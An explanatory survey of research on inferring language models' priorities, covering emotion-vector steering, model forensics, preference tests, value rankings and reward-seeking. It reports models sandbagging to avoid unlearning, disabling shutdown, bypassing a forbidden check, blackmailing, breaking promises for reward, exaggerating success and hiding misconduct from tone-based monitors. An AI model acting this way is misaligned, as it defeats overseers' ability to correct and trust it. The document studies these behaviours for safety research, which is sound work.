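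The two changes thus affected Claude's conduct about equally but its tone very differently. A supervisor watching for agitated wording would have noticed the first kind of cheating and missed some of the second. Similarly, a level-headed answer to the nurse wouldn't rule out an internal state that makes careless shortcuts more likely. The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on tone than a weak correlation would be, because the researchers caused the misconduct and saw that the wording didn't reveal it.

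The experiment doesn't show how often this happens without steering. The added vector might affect Claude's choices without triggering whatever normally produces desperate wording. Still, Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion could create the same mismatch, because the model might keep the internal representations and learn to hide them.

Asking the model may not help either. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added pain-related patterns to models' activations and asked the models what they noticed. The choices included pain, joy, a pattern about bread and no change. The models did not report pain.

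### Emotions, situations or topics

A vector named after an emotion may measure something else. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that the "desperate" vector tracks a kind of situation, such as an agent running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters would respond to them too. On this view, when Claude finds a way to cheat, the vector's activation falls because Claude is no longer stuck, whether or not any emotion has passed.

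Peiris draws on Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The results there do not fit a simple rule that negative emotions lead to bad behavior. In one episode, the model was working on an impossible proof. Its "desperate" vector rose during honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof. In other episodes, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia.

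Peiris also counts Claude's calm tone while cheating as evidence, because real desperation should have made the text look desperate. This argument is weaker, since people can act out of desperation while appearing calm, and post-training might keep Claude's style steady while the vector changes its choices. Peiris proposes a better test, which is to apply the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its rule-breaking and other internal features linked to concealment were active. If activity along the emotion vectors didn't change, the concealment would lie at right angles to them, and a monitor that tracked emotions would miss it. The difference between (6, −2) and (2, 1) lies at right angles to the stakes direction in the same way.

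Probes might simply be responding to emotional vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested this with 96 clinical descriptions that convey an emotion without naming it. In six models, probes still detected without error whether a text was emotional. Their performance at identifying which of eight emotions it conveyed was only 1 to 7 per cent lower than on texts with emotional keywords. So the probes don't depend on obvious words, but they could still be responding to the situation described.

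Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that Claude represents emotional concepts but object to calling them functional emotions. They argue that fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, whereas each pass through Claude's network has the same structure whichever emotion vectors are active. That structure is fixed for each token, but a model can still write more or fewer reasoning tokens over a whole answer. Researchers could therefore steer a model with the "afraid" vector and count its reasoning tokens to measure directly how the vector affects response time.

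Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on how people behave under the influence of an emotion. They say that these don't imply that Claude has subjective experience.

### The place and strength of an intervention

The emotion vectors represent emotion in the passage the model is processing and don't track Claude's own state over time. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the "afraid" vector can become active because of the character. The reading depends on where in the text researchers take it. At the end of a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user. At the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply, they reflect what Claude is about to write. In prompts where the user's emotion and the reply's should differ, readings at these two positions had a correlation of only 0.11.

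A high "afraid" reading at the end of the nurse's message might mean that the nurse sounds worried. A reading at the colon would be more relevant, but across eight test prompts, its correlation with the emotional content of Claude's reply was 0.87. It may partly measure the tone that Claude is about to adopt, in which case a grave answer and a high reading wouldn't be independent evidence of a priority. "Loving" rose at the colon in all eight prompts, including one about a boring sales report. That rise looks more like a general habit of preparing a kind reply than a response to anything at stake.

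Steering has a different weakness. It can push a model into states that never occur naturally. In the preference experiment, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation vector, whereas Khan and colleagues used changes of 1 to 5 per cent. *The Pain Axis* (2026) added increasing amounts of a pain direction to 25 models, and their text moved from loneliness and hurt to desperation and shame, and finally to repetition or nonsense.

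Steering can make a model behave oddly long before its text becomes incoherent. Moderate steering toward "anger" made Claude more likely to blackmail an executive over an affair, but under strong steering it told the whole company instead and lost its leverage. Disruption is a less likely explanation for the results of the preference experiment than for those of most steering experiments, because the effects of steering closely matched the preferences Claude showed without it.

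Another check is to compare emotion vectors with random ones. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), adding an emotion vector while a model interpreted a photograph made the matching emotion far more probable, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But Khan and colleagues found that their basic vector for positive versus negative emotion changed models' judgements of tweets less than the most effective of 50 random vectors did. When they removed the patterns of neutral text from their vector, it had a stronger effect than all 50.

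### Replications in other models

Two papers have used open models to repeat the first part of Anthropic's study. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two small assistants, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) generated a full set of 205,200 new stories and tested the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Both papers found the main axes along which the emotion vectors differed and compared these with people's ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is.

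| Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The figures for the two small assistants are biased upward because they are the best from any layer and either of two sets of stories. The pleasantness result is still solid, and finding it in Gemma 2 27B shows that a model can acquire this structure from human text alone. The intensity result is less reliable. When Apertus wrote the stories instead of Gemma, the best correlations for intensity in the small assistants were 0.17 and 0.21. Hollowell doesn't count intensity as replicated, because it appeared as a separate axis only in the later layers and only when all 171 emotions were included.

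Some of this structure may simply reflect the meanings of words. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness even in the numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before it combines information from different tokens. Individual readings can also be hard to interpret. At least 52 per cent of the emotion vectors were most active on a token that carries no concept of its own. Even when a document named the emotion, activity peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. A spike on one word of the nurse's message would therefore be weak evidence that the model was reacting to that word.

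Neither replication tested steering. *Under Pressure* (2026) did, but with only four prompts, each offering a choice between a proper solution and a shortcut. In a 2-billion-parameter model, a "pressure" vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 52 to 59 per cent, and a "calm" vector lowered it to 45 per cent. In a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the effects were reversed, and the calm vector raised the probability from 16 to 27 per cent. Neither result is firm with so few prompts, but a vector's name doesn't guarantee its effect. The evidence that a model can cheat more under an added "desperate" vector and still sound composed comes from Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

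## Telling rival explanations of a behaviour apart

A signal from a model's text or activations is weak evidence of a priority if it often appears without that priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient's safety is the dominant priority in 100 of 1,000 models. When a patient is waiting, 80 per cent of those 100 models write a longer answer. So do 40 per cent of the other 900, because of trained habits or the wording of the prompt. That makes 80 models with the priority and 360 without it, so the probability that a model has the priority, given that it wrote a longer answer, is

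80 / (80 + 360) = 18 per cent

This is Bayes' rule applied to counts. A more sensitive signal would hardly help. If all 100 models with the priority wrote longer answers, the probability would rise only to 22 per cent. But if a better experiment cut the false positive rate from 40 to 5 per cent, only 45 models without the priority would write longer answers, and the probability would be 80 / 125, or 64 per cent. It is therefore better to rule out other causes before looking for a stronger signal.

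Asking one model the same question many times doesn't rule out rival explanations. If ten long answers were independent evidence, each would double the odds, and together they would raise the probability from 10 to 99 per cent. But a model that writes long medical answers out of habit will probably do so all ten times. If each model either always lengthens its answer or never does, ten long answers provide no more evidence than one, which raises the probability only to 18 per cent.

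Repetition reduces only random error. Suppose a habit adds 100 tokens to a model's high-stakes answers and individual answers have a standard deviation of 300 tokens. If a researcher attributes the whole increase to the patient's safety, the typical error after *n* answers is

√(100² + 300²/*n*)

The error is 141 tokens with 9 answers and just over 100 with 900, and more answers can't bring it below 100. Testing more models helps only if they don't share the habit, and many assistants may share it because they learned from similar text and similar rewards.

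### Crossing stakes with conflict

A better experiment varies the stakes and the conflict separately. In the version without conflict, the nurse demands a bare yes or no about a dose that is safe for any adult, so "yes" is both safe and what the nurse asked for. In the version with conflict, the safe answer depends on the patient's kidneys. Each version comes once as a quiz question and once with a patient waiting. The average numbers of reasoning tokens might be:

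| | Low stakes | High stakes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| No conflict | 300 | 750 | 450 |

Only 50 of the 500 extra tokens in the top row can be attributed to the model weighing the patient's safety against the nurse's instruction, because the model adds 450 even when there is nothing to weigh. Someone who tested only the top row might attribute all 500 to that conflict. The comparison also removes any effect of difficulty that is the same at both levels of stakes, which matters because the question about kidneys is harder.

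Even the 50-token difference depends on how we measure the increase. The high-stakes prompt multiplied the length of the reasoning by 2.5 without conflict and by 2.25 with it, so the proportional increase was smaller with conflict. Difficulty tends to multiply the length of reasoning, so a proportional comparison may well be the right one. Researchers should choose between absolute and proportional comparisons before they see the results.

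Small remainders also take many more answers to detect. If token counts have a standard deviation of 300, about 6 answers to each prompt give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 500-token increase. Detecting the 50-token difference between the two increases with the same probability would take about 1,130 answers to each of the four prompts.

The model's choices are more informative than its token counts. Suppose it declines to confirm an unsafe dose 60 per cent of the time at low stakes and 90 per cent at high stakes. If it confirms a safe dose at both levels, the patient's safety is a plausible reason for the difference. If it also stops confirming the safe dose at high stakes, the stakes have probably just made it reluctant to commit itself.

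### Confusion or intent

Outside planned experiments, investigators often start from a single alarming action, such as an agent deleting the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term *model forensics* for finding out why a model took such an action. It calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent. The two need different remedies, because a filter that asks a person to approve destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to remove the monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

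They list ten alarming cases in which a closer look suggested a more innocent cause. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, apparently to protect themselves, but stopped when the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took precedence over finishing the problems. In another, Hopman and colleagues deleted an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its own goals, and blackmail fell from 86 to 18 per cent, though the remaining 18 per cent still needs explaining. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent cause.

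*Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method. Investigators read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations, then change the environment in ways that should affect the behaviour under some explanations and not others. Written reasoning can misrepresent why a model acted, but here it only has to suggest explanations to test. Since nobody knows a model's true motive, the investigators rely on agreement between tests that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

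*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model. The model had to add an automatic check to a code library so that nobody could save a change containing certain errors, and then save its own work. The library was already full of such errors, so the check blocked the model too. It could fix them all or bypass the check, but the prompt prohibited bypassing it. The model did so anyway in 13 per cent of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

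The researchers first asked whether the model cheated to avoid effort or because of a misunderstanding. If it was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and its cheating rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. If it wrongly believed that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation as an outsider, and it never did.

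Next the researchers looked for signs that the model knew the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work, knowing that a narrow review would miss the workaround. If the model wanted to hide its cheating, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but it did not. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that they could easily be wrong, because the model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

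The evidence for laziness isn't conclusive either. A model that honestly thought a huge clean-up lay outside its task might also think so less often as the clean-up shrank, so the smooth fall fits both explanations. Telling them apart therefore depends largely on the advice the model gave as an outsider, which may differ from its judgement while working. In a guessing game where the same model cheated by reading the file that held the answer, it called its own solution legitimate in 16 of 20 replies, but never called the same behaviour legitimate when judging it as an outsider.

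### When an edit makes the behaviour disappear

Deleting a sentence from a prompt can stop a behaviour without showing the motive behind it. In one test of deliberate failure, a model about to take an arithmetic test finds a document stating that developers will not deploy models that score above 50 per cent and will instead erase their knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 often gave wrong answers on purpose. Its reasoning suggested that it had taken the document as an instruction to do badly, although the behaviour looks like an attempt to protect itself. Researchers then made changes meant to clear up this confusion, without telling the model to do its best. The rate of deliberate failure fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent in DeepSeek-R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero in OpenAI's o3.

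Researchers who had studied o3 more closely disputed the conclusion for that model. They argued that some combination of edits can probably make almost any misbehaviour disappear. They had also varied the consequence and the wording of the request separately. In many versions where the request never mentioned deployment, o3 still failed deliberately when a high score would make it lose its deployment or its knowledge. With other consequences, it essentially never did, whatever the wording. If o3 simply took any surprising document as an instruction, the kind of consequence shouldn't have mattered so much.

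The first group accepted that it had overstated its conclusion about o3, but maintained that confusion was still a possible explanation. Neither side claimed that o3 fails deliberately only because it wants to be deployed. Testing two features in every combination, as in the nurse example, gave more useful evidence than removing one cue, which shows only that the behaviour depended on that cue.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss a real cause. Researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a later model, to improve an email to investors from a company based in Myanmar. The model found that the company's main customer was using its product to watch an ethnic minority, and it warned the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59 per cent, a difference that could be chance. But after the researchers removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same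 move lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent. The country had made little difference at first because there were stronger reasons for concern, any of which was enough to prompt a warning.

Investigators can use the same method after real incidents. Anthropic examined cases in which its models attacked real computer systems while trying to solve cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it thought it was in a simulation, which would make the attacks a mistake. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. So its belief in a simulation can't be the whole explanation, although the edit may not have removed that belief completely. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, which suggests that finishing the task outweighed avoiding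 harm in that setting.

Telling rival explanations apart is slow, and reading a model's internal state hasn't yet made it faster. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and explains it by editing the prompt. They then had AI agents predict what the edits would do. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents with only the transcript.

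### What models say they like and what they pay for

Economists distinguish between *stated* preferences, which people report, and *revealed* preferences, which we infer from their choices. Someone who says they love opera but never buys a ticket may like it less than they say. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) applied this distinction to three Claude models. They were interested in whether AI systems could have welfare, but their method is also relevant to studying priorities.

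The researchers first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about, to identify its favourite themes. They then built a virtual corridor with four rooms, each holding 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on its favourite themes, another had coding problems, another had repetitive tasks and the last had criticism and belittling remarks. The themes changed rooms between sessions so that a habit of choosing room 1 wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for its theme. After a tour, the model could move around, read letters or wait.

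In some sessions the model explored freely. In others, after it had read four letters, the rooms began to charge or pay coins:

| Letters | Cost to enter | Payment for entering |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite themes | 20 | 2 |
| Coding problems | 10 | 10 |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Criticism | 2 | 20 |

Models with a real preference should give up some coins for their favourite letters, and perhaps switch rooms if staying costs too many coins. Across 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between what the models said they liked and what they chose, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others.

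However, the coins were a weak test. A model that had to pay started with 200 coins, and entering all four rooms once cost 42. It paid to enter a room, not for each letter it read, so it could spend 20 coins and read everything in its favourite room. When models earned coins for entering rooms instead, a model could collect 20 for entering the room with criticism and leave without reading anything. Charging per letter and giving the model fewer coins would force a real choice. It would also help to know how much the model valued the coins, because its willingness to spend them reveals little if they were worthless to it.

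Tagliabue and Dung argue that when several independent measures agree, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. But it is hard to make measures of a language model independent. If post-training taught a model to play a character who enjoys philosophy, the model may both say that it likes philosophy and walk into the philosophy room because the character would. This would still be a stable pattern of behaviour, which is all that the definition of a dominant priority requires, but the agreement between the measures wouldn't show whether there is more to the pattern than playing a character.

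In a second experiment, the models rated their own autonomy, purpose and personal growth on a scale adapted from psychology. These ratings generally changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing the meaning. Self-ratings that depend on wording are poor evidence of priorities, even if the same models choose their letters fairly consistently.

### Ranking values by their conflicts

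A more direct approach is to make a model choose between conflicting values many times and count how often it chooses each. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduced LitmusValues, which does this with 16 values, such as privacy, care and creativity, drawn partly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to how their models should behave. It gives models 3,000 dilemmas in areas such as healthcare and scientific research, in which the options favour different values, and combines each model's choices into a ranking of the values.

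Models generally ranked privacy high and creativity low. Their priorities differed depending on whether a dilemma affected people or other AI systems, so a single list can't describe a model in every setting. The rankings also helped to predict risky behaviour, both in the dilemmas and on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The HarmBench result is the better evidence, because a ranking built from a set of dilemmas should predict behaviour in those dilemmas. Even care, which sounds harmless, helped to predict risk, so a high rank for an attractive value doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

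This kind of ranking depends on what is at stake in the dilemmas. If a typical dilemma sets a serious breach of privacy against a small act of kindness, privacy will usually win even in a model that cares more about kindness. To separate a model's values from the size of the stakes, researchers could vary the stakes on each side and look for the point where the choice changes, much as they would to find the certainty equivalent of a gamble. For example, they might ask how many patients must be at risk before a model reveals one patient's secret.

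A model's apparent priorities also depend on the form of its answer. ConflictScope, another test from 2025, used a language model to write conflicts between any two values from a chosen list, then compared models' multiple-choice answers with their written replies to a simulated user. In the written replies, models gave less weight to protective values such as avoiding harm and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy. A model that chooses the cautious option in a multiple-choice test might be less cautious when replying to a user. Placing a detailed ranking of values in the models' instructions brought their replies moderately closer to that ranking, so such tests partly measure the effect of the developer's instructions.

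The choice of conflicts also limits which values a ranking can compare. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a theory that arranges ten human values in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides. Four of their twelve pairs set power or achievement against benevolence or universalism. The other eight set self-direction, stimulation or hedonism against security, conformity or tradition. This ensures that the values in each pair conflict. But no pair compares a value from the first group with one from the second, so wins and losses alone can't show whether a model puts benevolence above security. To study the nurse's question, an experimenter would need conflicts among the considerations it involves, such as obedience, accuracy and the patient's safety.

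### Trained reflex or pursuit of reward

All these tests look for values, but a model's odd behaviour may come from the rewards it received in training. The program or model that scores its attempts is called a *grader*, and researchers disagree about what a model learns from being graded. It might acquire reflexes, which are habits that once earned high scores and now appear whenever something triggers them. Or it might learn to work out what the grader wants and supply it, which is called *reward-seeking*. The two can look identical until something changes:

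| Explanation of a careful answer | Stakes rise, grading stays the same | Grading reverses, stakes stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reflex | Changes only if the new wording contains a trigger | No change |
| Reward-seeking | Changes only if the model expects a different answer to score well | Reverses |
| Priority on the patient's safety | More care to avoid harm | No change |

The strongest evidence for reward-seeking comes from Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which reverses the grading while keeping the task the same. The researchers trained the model to hold a belief about what the grader wants, using invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that present it as true. Stating this in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise the statement as a trick and respond to what it thinks the experimenter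 wants.

Teaching a model only that graders like a certain style of code wouldn't show whose preference it follows, because it might use that style on the assumption that users like it too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. One copy learned that the grader prefers style A and the user prefers style B, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more A and the second more B, the model is following the grader. The researchers also used the company's leadership and a fictional EU regulation in place of the user or the grader. They started with pure style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has no obvious reason of its own to prefer either.

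They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The preference for the grader tended to grow during the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed relatively little. If the documents had merely made the models more obedient to any authority the documents described, the differences between the other authorities should have grown too.

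The researchers then studied honesty. A model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke its promise when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column shows that the model's honesty depended on who was thought to reward it. The right-hand column alone would suggest that training had made the model more honest. A fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises can't explain a difference of 78 percentage points between two copies of the same model.

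The researchers also tested the method on models whose leanings they had reason to expect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results for two models that Redwood Research, a separate safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in grading. The average difference in favour of the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the particular tricks the models had learned, so something broader must have changed, at least in gpt-oss-120b. The researchers also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each model had been trained to favour.

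Ordinary use provides some evidence that such behaviours are reflexes rather than attempts to earn approval or reward. Some experienced users report that Claude Opus keeps exaggerating its successes even after readily accepting that they dislike this. A model trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless grader, should adapt once it knows what the user thinks. Likewise, OpenAI's later models kept mentioning goblins after the personality that had been rewarded for it was gone. A model that pursued reward everywhere would also waste much effort on tricks that work only in training, and would be far less useful than current models.

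Models trained to cheat provide further support. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b a general readiness to cheat, rather than a handful of tricks, by training them on many programming tasks with exploitable grading. The models cheated in some new settings, including a chess test. But they sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, or made little effort to exploit the situation. A model determined to get reward should have taken the easy opportunities.

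The evidence on both sides can be disputed. Models may miss shortcuts because they lack skill, and reports from ordinary use conflict, since people who leave models alone with long, difficult programming tasks describe frequent cheating. On the other side, the versions of o3 had no safety training, so their behaviour may not be a good guide to that of the assistant the public used. But the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a released model, leaned towards the grader by 33 points. The more careful defenders of the reflex account accept that models adapt to graders when they expect a score, but deny that this explains the annoying habits that persist in conversations where nobody is scoring the model.

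Some behaviours may be trained reflexes and others a search for reward. The two may also differ only in degree, since varied training could produce reflexes that respond to so many features of a situation that they work much like a search for reward. *Model Incrimination* offers some support for this idea, finding that cheating on graded tasks is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. Even so, a model may work out what a grader wants without desiring reward, much as volunteers in a psychology experiment may guess its purpose and play along. Apollo Research's method measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but doesn't show whether approval is the model's final aim or a means to something else.

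Changing the stakes alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, and instructions do little to stop it, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that most of the cheating disappears when the model's opponent is a human. The model may be considering that a person could lose unfairly, it may expect a grader to disapprove, or the human opponent may make the situation look less like the puzzles that trigger the cheating.

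For the nurse's question, researchers could vary both the stakes and the model's beliefs about grading. They would train one copy of an open model on documents claiming that graders reward short, direct medical answers, and another on documents claiming that graders reward long, cautious ones. Both copies would then answer the quiz version and the version with a patient waiting. Suppose the first copy gives the nurse a short answer and the second a long one, but both refuse to give the unsafe "yes" more often when a patient is waiting. Length would then depend on what the model believes graders reward, and the refusals would be much better evidence than length that the model acts to keep the patient safe.
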